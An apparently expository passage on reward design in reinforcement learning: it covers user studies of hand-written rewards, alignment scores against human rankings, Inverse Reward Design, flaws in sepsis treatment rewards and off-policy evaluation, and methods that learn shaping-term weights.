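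In 83% of the sessions, the participant mistakenly ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and turned the ranking into numbers. One participant, who considered quenching thirst more important than eating, assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The ranking is sensible for individual moments, but the optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

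Adding up the rewards over a whole trip shows why. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps from the water. If the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, which happens 39% of the time, it collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way and about 8.7 while eating. It then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of 2.4 points in 28 steps. Standing at the water for 28 steps earns at least 4.8 points, even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time, so the agent does better by staying there than by making even a trip that goes well.

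Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water. According to Booth and colleagues, the same participant wrote a reward function that gives 0.5 for exactly that condition and fails when food and water are far apart.

The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that they had tried and abandoned a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less reliable because the threshold for doing better was about four extra fed steps per episode, and the test ignored the algorithm that the participant had chosen. Some differences were large, though. One participant abandoned a reward that kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode under one algorithm, in favour of one that kept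 them fed for 0.2.

A professional with months to spend would probably do better than someone with an hour on an unfamiliar puzzle. But tuning a driving reward involves more weights and slower training, and there is usually no exact way to compute the best policy.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

It is possible to catch the drinking agent without training anything, by calculating the return of a few example runs and checking whether the best ones come out on top. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, a program ranks the same runs by return, and the score compares the two rankings pair by pair:

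score = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Their example has four items. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

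| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By return | Safe drive | Gamble | Parked | Crash |
| By a person | Safe drive | Parked | Gamble | Crash |

Of the six possible pairs, five agree and one does not. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

A crash penalty of 100 lowers the gamble's value to −1 and raises the score to a perfect 1, but any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven still earns more than a parked one. The score can detect a fault only if the list contains a pair that exposes it, so an auditor worried about rarer crashes has to add gambles with lower crash rates. The score also weights every pair equally. If the safe drive were worth −1 and a crash −50, parking would rank first and the agent would stay parked, yet the score would again be 0.67.

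The method still has practical advantages. It needs only a ranking of runs, not a true reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if all the runs start from the same state. The ranking can also be fairly short. On Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 runs, and with 25 runs the correlation was 0.93.

Muslimani and colleagues repeatedly asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two Hungry Thirsty rewards. When participants saw only the numbers, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the score, and 95% when they were also shown a chart of the two rankings. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the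 reward function and guess what will happen".

In one pair, for example, the rewards [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] differ only in the second number, but agents trained on the first stayed fed for about 32 steps per episode and agents trained on the second for about one.

The conditions favoured the score because the "expert" ranking came from counting fed steps, which was also how the researchers decided which reward was better. A real expert would have to rank the runs by eye, which takes time and introduces mistakes.

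### From tuning weights to learning them

In a harder follow-up test, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set weights from scratch for the eight features of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, and about half also saw the alignment score.

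Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of episodes when participants saw the score and 20% when they did not. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. In the group without the score, the standard error was as large as the average, which is what one success and four complete failures would produce. The score helped even though participants in the other group could have worked it out from the returns on their screens. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

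The researchers then had an algorithm do the adjusting. The original score is no use for this because it changes in jumps, as pairs flip from one order to the other, and gives no hint about which way to move a weight in between. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α × difference in return)

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, the average approaches the original score, provided there are no ties.

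The standard method fits a Bradley–Terry model using a measure of error called cross-entropy, and it differs from Soft-TAC most on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. Such a pair still has a strong effect on the weights under cross-entropy, but hardly any under Soft-TAC, because tanh is almost flat there. This helps when the person mislabelled the pair or when no choice of weights could fit it. In safety-critical work it could also be a drawback, because the pair with little effect might be the only one that shows a rare kind of accident.

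On Lunar Lander, with all 148 pairs, the results were as follows:

| Source of the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 20% |
| People with the score | 63% |
| Learned by cross-entropy | 60% |
| Learned by Soft-TAC | 72% |
| The simulator's own reward | 100% |

The gap between the two learning methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). All the failures under cross-entropy were crashes, compared with about 37% under Soft-TAC, where the rest were safe landings in the wrong place. The simulator's own reward, a weighted sum of the same eight features, performed best, so better weights existed than those the participants or the algorithms found.

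The researchers also used the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where they learned only one or two weights. For fast driving, they learned the weight on progress along the track from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. Cross-entropy gave a weight of about 0.5 and Soft-TAC about 7, against a default of 1. The Soft-TAC agents lapped in 270 seconds, compared with 277 for cross-entropy and 276 for the default. For an aggressive style, both methods reduced the collision penalty to about zero, but Soft-TAC put more weight on overtaking, and its agents collided and left the track more often. Muslimani and colleagues did three training runs per method and no significance tests.

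These learned rewards are as easy to read as hand-weighted ones. Anyone can see that a collision weight of zero means the car isn't penalized for hitting others, and can reject that reward before training starts. However, people chose the features, and the method would not have revealed a missing one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods try to improve the weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer will get some weights wrong, so it has the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

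In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which she had not considered, so the reward's value for lava is arbitrary. A robot that simply maximizes this reward may drive into the lava.

The alternative starts from a model of the designer. Let w be the true weights and w′ the written ones. Then

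P(w′ given w) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w′ produces on the test maps)

A designer is more likely to write weights that work well on the maps she considered, and β measures how reliably she does so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, given the weights she wrote. Those maps contained no lava, so rewards that differ only in their lava weight fit the evidence equally well, and the robot stays uncertain about the true lava weight.

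A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still cross it if it plans for the average reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can take a 6-step route across one square of lava or a 10-step route around it. If it considers lava weights of −5, 0 and 5 equally likely, the short route is worth −11, −6 or −1. The average is −6, the same as if the lava weight were zero, so the robot prefers the short route to the long one, which is worth −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible weights. Here that is −11, so the robot goes around.

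On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector, although it worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava. However, the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, and the researchers acknowledge that it would also go around a pot of gold. They suggest having the robot ask the designer about such cases.

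The method depends on the written reward working in the situations the designer considered. Booth and colleagues see their study as supporting this approach, because many of their participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. But five of the 30 failed even in the easy layout, and the common mistake of ranking individual moments instead of adding up reward over whole runs was systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of the designer's errors, left systematic errors to later work, and did not test human designers.

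### Working out the effect before training

To tune weights by hand, a designer needs to read them and foresee how they will act together over a whole run. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, only two of the 24 practitioners judged their rewards by scoring example runs, though this takes only a few lines of arithmetic on Hungry Thirsty. Judging rewards this way is harder on Lunar Lander, which has eight weights. Participants without the alignment score could see the returns of all 30 clips, but most of the landings still failed.

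Designers also have to think of the example runs they compare. A crash and a parked car are easy to think of, but training explores behaviour that nobody has listed. For the bicycle, few people would have thought to include riding in circles around the starting point.

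## Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become a standard test case for reinforcement learning agents that treat patients. Researchers usually train and evaluate these agents on hospital records, because the agents can't practise on patients the way a driving agent can practise in a simulator, crashing thousands of times while its designers adjust the reward.

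Doctors give septic patients intravenous fluids to support their blood pressure and, if fluids aren't enough, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients who need vasopressors die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still under debate. Too much fluid can harm the organs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) divided the records of 17,898 patients into four-hour steps. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston. The state is a list of 48 numbers, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. At each step the agent picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.

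### Paying only for survival

The simplest reward depends only on whether the patient survives. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from Imperial College London, was trained with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) considers this kind of reward less prone to mistakes than one with more terms, but harder to learn from. A patient may go through 20 dosing decisions before the single reward arrives, and it doesn't show which decisions mattered.

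A survival reward also reflects only whether the patient survives. A patient who recovers fully earns the same +100 as one who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, a death that comes 17 steps later, or nearly three days, still carries 84% of the penalty.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared a reward for survival with one for correcting the patient's immediate circulatory problem. The short-term reward produced policies closer to what doctors did, probably because treatment guidelines have a similar short-term aim.

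### Adding organ failure and lactate

Raghu and colleagues kept a reward for the outcome, +15 for surviving the intensive-care stay and −15 for dying, and added a shaping reward at every earlier step:

F = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × ΔSOFA − 2 × tanh(Δlactate)

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Δ again means the change over a step. SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so the worst total is 24. Blood lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen, as happens when sepsis lowers blood pressure. The first term is a small penalty for organ failure that isn't improving, while the others penalise deterioration and reward recovery.

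| Event | Reward from that term |
|---|---|
| SOFA stays at 8 | −0.025 |
| SOFA rises by 1 | −0.125 |
| Lactate rises by 1 | −1.52 |
| Lactate rises by 10 | −2.00 |
| Patient survives the stay | +15 |
| Patient dies | −15 |

Raghu and colleagues used tanh because lactate occasionally jumps by far more than usual, and they didn't want one jump to outweigh the final outcome. They chose the three weights after trying several values, much as the driving teams did.

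Reading the formula reveals some odd consequences. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate is penalised as much as a rise of 12 points in SOFA, which is half the scale. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is the same at 1 as at 20, although the paper describes the reward as penalising high scores. That penalty applies at every step to a patient whose score stays at 8, but never to one whose score alternates between 8 and 9.

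### The order of the lactate readings

The lactate term has a more serious problem. Suppose lactate rises by 2 in one step and falls by 1 in each of the next two. The patient ends where they began, but the term adds up to

−2 × tanh(2) + 2 × tanh(1) + 2 × tanh(1) ≈ −1.93 + 1.52 + 1.52 ≈ +1.12

(The total uses the unrounded values.) The tanh flattens large changes more than small ones, so one big rise costs less than two small falls earn back. Reversing the order reverses the sign:

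| Lactate readings | Total from the lactate term |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 2 | +1.12 |
| 2, 3, 4, 2 | −1.12 |

If the rest of the patient's state also ends where it began, potential-based shaping must give all three histories the same total, because the steps in between cancel out. The lactate term is therefore not potential-based and can change which policy is best. Riachi and colleagues also point out that the paper's intermediate rewards aren't potential-based.

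The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so, ignoring discounting, the agent would accept a drop of up to 3.7 percentage points in the patient's chance of survival to gain 1.12 points of reward. Capping the term at each step doesn't limit its total. If lactate rises by 10 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next ten, the term adds up to about +13, nearly as much as the reward for survival.

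The formula has this flaw, but that is not evidence that a trained policy exploited it. To exploit it, an agent would have to use only records of what doctors had done to find doses that make lactate surge and then fall slowly.

The designer can repair the reward by applying tanh to the suitably scaled lactate level, rather than to the change in lactate, and using the result as a potential. Riachi and colleagues suggest an estimate of the patient's risk of death as another possible potential.

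Later papers kept the original form. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses all three weights. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same terms and attributes its weights to clinicians. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the weight on SOFA changes from 0.125 to 1, so a rise of 1 in lactate now affects the reward as much as a 1.5-point change in SOFA, instead of a 12-point change. Its printed formula also subtracts the new lactate reading from itself, which would make the lactate term zero at every step, but this is presumably a misprint.

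In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that studies should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main analysis. If a small change in the reward weights produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and haven't identified the best policy.

Some faults are in the measurements, so a reader can't find them from the formula alone. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SOFA's circulation score depends on the vasopressor dose. Under the original scoring, a patient with low blood pressure gets 1 point, and a patient on a low dose of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, gets 3. Starting the drug can therefore reduce the agent's reward by 0.25 before it has any effect on the patient. A reader would need to know how doctors calculate SOFA to see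 this.

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) bases its reward on a smoothed SOFA score and puts lactate in a separate safety constraint. Zhao favours separate constraints for absolute clinical limits, since an agent can accept even a large penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

### Why the sickest patients got less treatment

Raghu and colleagues' policy resembled the doctors' for most patients, including in its sparing use of vasopressors. It differed for patients with SOFA scores above 15, for whom Riachi and colleagues report that it recommended lower doses of both treatments. Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of such patients and warn against relying on the policy for them.

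Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, saw the same tendency to undertreat the sickest patients in experiments that rewarded only survival, so the shaping reward may not be the cause. Nearly all very sick patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many of them died. Hardly any went untreated, so the algorithm had poor results for treatment and no evidence that withholding it would be worse.

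Work on the reward could not have revealed this problem, which came from the patients and treatments included in the data. The choice of available actions can matter as much. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent that could only decide whether to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than doctors because it had no other treatment available. The overuse disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors.

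They also tested how much the doses depend on how the program summarises the patient. The program sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and treated everyone in a group alike. They repeated the sorting from four different random starting points, with the same data and reward. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Even a doctor who fully understood the survival reward could not tell from it which of these policies was in use.

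### Judging a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a candidate policy, using data from patients whose doctors chose the treatment themselves. Researchers have to rely on it because they can't try each policy on patients and measure mortality.

A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment matches the new policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

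probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose / probability that doctors give it

If the new policy recommends only one dose at each step, a patient whose doctor gave a different dose even once gets zero weight in the estimate. Patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data averaged 13 steps. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, the chance of matching the policy at all 13 steps would be 1 in 8,192, so the estimate would depend on about two of the 19,275 patients.

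With rewards of ±100, the true value of any policy must lie between −100 and 100, but the basic estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more. Weighted methods reduced the variation but introduced some bias. One of them, which relied partly on a model of how patients respond, seemed to show the learned policy outperforming the doctors, but a method without such a model showed no advantage.

The model overestimated the learned policy's score. It estimated about 70, but with γ = 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score about 51. Reaching 70 would require every patient to survive and stays to become less than half as long.

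More patients would reduce the random variation but not confounding, which occurs when the analysis doesn't account for something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so treatment can look harmful when it helps. Raghu and colleagues found that moderately ill patients died least often when doctors gave the doses the policy recommended. This could mean the policy is good, but the same pattern would appear if the policy recommended ordinary doses and doctors departed from those mainly when a patient was doing badly.

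### Keeping rewards close to what doctors do

Designers can partly address this problem by choosing rewards whose policies can be evaluated from the records. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) applies two tests to a set of reward weights. The resulting policy must score about as well as the doctors under that reward, and a cautious statistical estimate of its score must not fall too far below the ordinary estimate. If the designer's weights fail, a program searches for the nearest ones that pass.

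Their clinical example was when to take patients off mechanical ventilators, using 6,883 intensive-care admissions. The three weights apply, in order, to penalties for more than 48 hours of ventilation, for having to put the patient back on the ventilator, and for abnormal vital signs while off it. The researchers measured the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients whose records contribute to the estimate:

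| Where the designer put the weight | Effective sample before | Effective sample after | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on long ventilation | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| All on going back on the ventilator | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| All on abnormal vital signs | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| Equally on all three | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

The adjustment helped every time, although even 119 is a small part of the 3,883 test admissions. The weights are also easy to inspect. A designer could quickly spot and reject the −0.06 in the third row, which turns a penalty into a small bonus for taking a patient off the ventilator when that patient later has to go back on.

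Most of the weights that passed both tests heavily penalise abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that doctors tend to be too cautious about taking patients off, which lengthens stays. Their tests can therefore build the same caution into the reward. They see the method as a way to make small improvements, with each round of use providing data for the next.

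Inverse reinforcement learning infers the whole reward from the doctors' decisions. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) used it to study what doctors are trying to achieve when they give vasopressors for sepsis. The usual methods assume that the recorded decisions are nearly optimal under some unknown reward. If doctors systematically start a drug too late, the algorithm will look for a reward under which starting late is right. Riachi and colleagues point out that this undermines the aim of improving on current practice. Keeping only the patients who did well does little to solve this, because it removes many of the severe cases.

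The inferred weights may not reveal the doctors' priorities either, because a policy trained with very different weights can match the doctors' decisions about as well. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Yu and colleagues that inferred seven weights for ventilation and sedation in intensive care. The resulting policy matched doctors' sedation doses 54.2% of the time, and a policy trained with all seven weights equal matched them 53.5% of the time. For ventilation, the figures were 99.6% and 99.7%.

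### Learning from discharge summaries

Doctors also record their opinions of how a patient's treatment went. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used these opinions to train a neural reward model on 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read each discharge summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. They then paired patients with different scores and fitted the reward with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gave more weight to larger score differences and to summaries with more information about sepsis.

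Three clinicians checked the scores for 150 summaries. The language model agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the scores reflect the summaries, but the clinicians did not review the fitted reward or the doses the policy recommended.

The scoring instructions contain a value judgement. A sudden death, which different care might have prevented, scores 1, and a slow death from overwhelming illness scores 2, so the reward model learns to score the slow death higher. This ranking may be reasonable for judging the quality of care, but it is less clearly a suitable goal for an agent. A reader can find and dispute the judgement in the instructions, but in the network it is spread over thousands of parameters.

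Tan and colleagues compared their reward with rewards based on survival alone, on SOFA and lactate, and on vital signs. Totals from their reward correlated at 0.48 with the number of days patients spent alive without organ support in the first week, compared with 0.38, 0.30 and 0.22 for the others. Some of this advantage is built in, because they instructed the language model to account for organ failure and recovery when scoring the summaries.

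The policies are harder to compare. The researchers measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and whether patients did worse when the gap was larger. The link between this gap and deaths was about equally strong for the new policy and for those trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. The new policy had the strongest link with days free of organ support and with the amount of treatment patients received. The link with treatment could be largely automatic. If a policy mostly recommends low doses, the patients furthest from it are those who received high doses, and they tend to be sicker. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how their illness developed afterwards. The pattern held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the same bias could be present there. The paper presents its results as associations, not as effects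 of treatment.

It does offer one way to inspect the neural reward, a plot of the average reward for every combination of doses. Higher doses earned less reward in mildly ill patients, while moderate doses earned more than minimal ones in the sickest. A clinician can check whether this pattern looks sensible, but averages over 48 patient variables may hide individual cases where the reward is wrong.

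### Clinicians and trials

Clinicians can review the recommendations without interpreting the reward. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for assessing the AI Clinician. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation that used safe and unsafe recommendations checked by independent intensive-care specialists. It also discusses the difficulty that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer. A panel can recognise a dose that most doctors would refuse to give, but a system meant to improve on normal practice will sometimes recommend unusual doses for good reason.

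A trial can settle some of these disagreements. OVISS, a reinforcement learning study, examined when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned strategy added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, advises caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier trials would suggest. In those trials, the relative risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with no benefit.

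*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares starting vasopressin early, at 0.1, with starting it late, at 0.4. The trial randomly assigns the strategy each hospital follows at a given time. It will measure deaths within 28 days under each strategy, but it doesn't test the OVISS policy itself.

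## Learning how much weight a shaping term deserves

The sepsis reward gives its lactate term the same weight for every patient at every step, although the term may help in some situations and mislead in others. A designer who suspects this can change the weight, retrain the agent and look again. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, hand that job to an algorithm. A person supplies a shaping term f(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s. A small neural network, z(s, a), learns how much the term should count there, and the agent trains on

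r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where r is the true reward. Their method, BiPaRS (pronounced "bypass"), offers a fairly direct test of the claim that learned shaping performs better, because setting z to 1 everywhere gives back the designer's own reward.

### Choosing a reward by its results

BiPaRS solves one problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which looks for a policy that maximizes the combined reward under the current weights. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the resulting policy earns more true reward. Shaping reward doesn't count in the outer problem, so a term that rewards the agent for going in circles should lose its weight.

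The idea of judging a reward by the behaviour it produces comes from work on "optimal rewards" by Satinder Singh and colleagues around 2010. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that an agent with limited planning ability may do better at a task if it pursues a reward other than the task's own. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. Suppose the cart in the corridor can look only one step ahead. From A it sees no reward in either direction. An extra point for each step nearer the charger leads it to B and then to the charger, but the same extra point sends a far-sighted cart with γ = 0.9 round the loop forever.

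An early algorithm for finding such rewards worked only with agents that plan by searching ahead, according to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022). In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh extended the approach to agents that learn without a model of their surroundings. Their algorithm learns the whole added reward, known as an intrinsic reward, whereas BiPaRS learns only the weight and leaves f as the designer wrote it.

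To improve the weights, the program needs to know which way to move the parameters of z. Hu and colleagues prove that the answer combines two quantities for each state and action the agent meets. One is the true return to expect after that action. The other is how much a small change in z's parameters would raise the probability of choosing it. Multiplying the two and averaging gives the outer gradient, the direction that makes valuable actions more likely. The program can estimate the first quantity from runs. The second is difficult because z affects the policy only through training, and nobody can write down the finished policy as a formula in z. The paper offers three approximations:

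- **Explicit mapping** feeds z to the policy network as an extra input. The program can then compute directly how the action probabilities respond to it.
- **Meta-gradient learning** looks at the latest policy update and works out how that update would have differed under slightly different weights. It ignores the effect of the weights on earlier updates.
- **Incremental meta-gradient learning** carries those earlier effects forward as well. In its full form the cost grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters, so doubling the policy's size multiplies the cost by eight.

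For a simulated humanoid, the researchers had to shrink the policy network and drop the most expensive part of the incremental calculation.

### Positive, zero and negative weights

The cart shows what the weights do. Let f be 1 for each step nearer to the charger and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9, and suppose that backing up at A leaves the cart where it is. Only the weights on the forward steps from A and B matter:

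| Weight at A | Weight at B | Straight to the charger | Looping forever | Staying at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.65 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −5.26 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | −1.1 | −10.53 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.26 | 0 |

A positive weight uses the term as the designer intended, zero removes it, and a negative weight swaps bonuses and penalties. The weights in the first row produce the loop, and those in the fifth keep the cart at home, so both rows earn a true return of 0. The other four rows all send the cart straight to the charger for a true return of 2.7, so they are equally good solutions to the outer problem. Using the same weight at both squares gives this result for any value between about −1.4 and 0.8. A weight of −1 at both squares is therefore not evidence that moving nearer is bad, nor is the 2 in the last row evidence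 that moving nearer matters twice as much at B.

### Good shaping and bad shaping

Hu and colleagues ran their main tests on cart-pole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The helpful shaping term adds 0.1 when the agent pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning, which straightens the pole. They trained every agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

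When the agent could choose between two forces, PPO on the true reward alone reached about 170 steps. Every method that used this shaping term came close to 200, including plain addition with a weight of 1. When the agent could choose any force, the differences were small. In this second task, the two meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS did give the useful term more weight, raising its average from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. But learning the weights gained little because the designer's reward already worked.

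The researchers then reversed the term, so that it subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent corrected the lean. Plain addition performed poorly throughout, as did dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method that learns a potential from any supplied reward. When the agent could choose any force, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps and the two meta-gradient versions about 180, roughly what PPO had reached without shaping. When the agent had only two forces to choose from, they did slightly better than unshaped PPO. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalty for good pushes into a bonus.

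When the researchers froze those weights and trained new policies with them, the agents learned faster and performed better in the end than unshaped PPO. The negative weights had roughly restored the original helpful term.

This is strong evidence that the method can protect an agent from a bad shaping term, but weaker evidence that it beats a competent designer, for three reasons. The designer's reward in the comparison was a deliberately reversed term with an untuned weight of 1. Hu and colleagues also set the learning rate of the weights fifty times higher in the harmful test than in the helpful one, to move them quickly away from their starting value of 1. Finally, a designer who knew the term was harmful could have deleted it.

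The third reason comes from the paper's own experiments. The researchers replaced the network z with a single learned number for all states, and this version learned better and faster than every other method, with both the helpful term and the harmful one. Anyone can read this version, and it is the closest thing in the experiments to a well-tuned hand-weighted reward.

The network helped when the term was good in some states and bad in others. In another test, the term rewarded correct pushes when the pole leaned right and penalised them when it leaned left. No single weight suits both cases, and BiPaRS did best. With random shaping rewards, BiPaRS again beat the other shaping methods, but its best scores (about 170 steps with a free choice of force and 150 with two forces) were no better than those of PPO without shaping.

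A second set of experiments used five simulated robots, including a hopper and a humanoid. The shaping term rewarded them for keeping average joint torque below 0.25, which conflicts with the true reward. On the hopper, the two meta-gradient versions did far better than plain addition, dynamic potential-based advice and a method that treats the torque limit as a constraint. All three of these other methods had to make some use of the limit, so these results also concern recovery from bad advice.

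### Reading a map of the weights

Hu and colleagues suggest that learned weights can help designers by showing how good their rewards are. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. They trained an agent on a grid with 100 points for reaching a corner and a misguided bonus of 50 for entering the centre. An agent trained on the sum of these rewards can keep returning to the centre. Their algorithm learned a negative weight there, and a map of the weights shows the designer which square caused the problem.

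Maps of the learned weights are harder to interpret when the right weights aren't known in advance. For the cart-pole test with mixed shaping, Hu and colleagues plotted the weights for 100 states, varying the cart's position and the pole's angle while holding both velocities fixed. The weights change considerably with both position and angle. The change with angle makes sense because the shaping term is helpful on one side and harmful on the other. The shaping term doesn't depend on position, however. Position may still matter because a run ends if the cart strays too far from the centre, but the variation could also be an accident of training.

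The map comes from explicit mapping, which makes it even harder to interpret. Explicit mapping gives the policy z as an input, and the outer gradient changes z through this input. A weight may be high because feeding that value to the policy network leads to good actions, rather than because f should have more influence in that state.

The map's colours may also mean nothing where f is 0, because z has no effect on the reward there. The map shows the weights at only one moment, but earlier weights also affected the policy. On the hopper, the torque first fell and then rose again as the weights changed. A two-dimensional map can vary only two quantities at once, which is manageable for the four numbers that describe cart-pole but not for the 48 in the sepsis records.

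An auditor can still learn a good deal by multiplying the shaping term f by its weight z. The term "minus 0.1 for correcting the lean" is readable, but with a weight of −2 the agent receives a bonus of 0.2 for correcting it. An auditor who read only f would mistake this bonus for a penalty. Once training ends, the auditor can freeze z, calculate z × f for particular runs, and apply the same checks as for any other reward.

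### Letting the algorithm write more of the reward

Gupta and colleagues give the algorithm more freedom. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × r + φ₃(s) × f

The function φ₃ weights the designer's f, as z does, while φ₂ can change the weight of the true reward and φ₁ is an extra, learned reward. BARFI also learns the discount factor used in training and favours low values, which encourage it to learn rewards that immediately reflect whether an action was good. The designer's f is as readable as before, but φ₁ can outweigh it, and no reason is given for the rewards φ₁ assigns.

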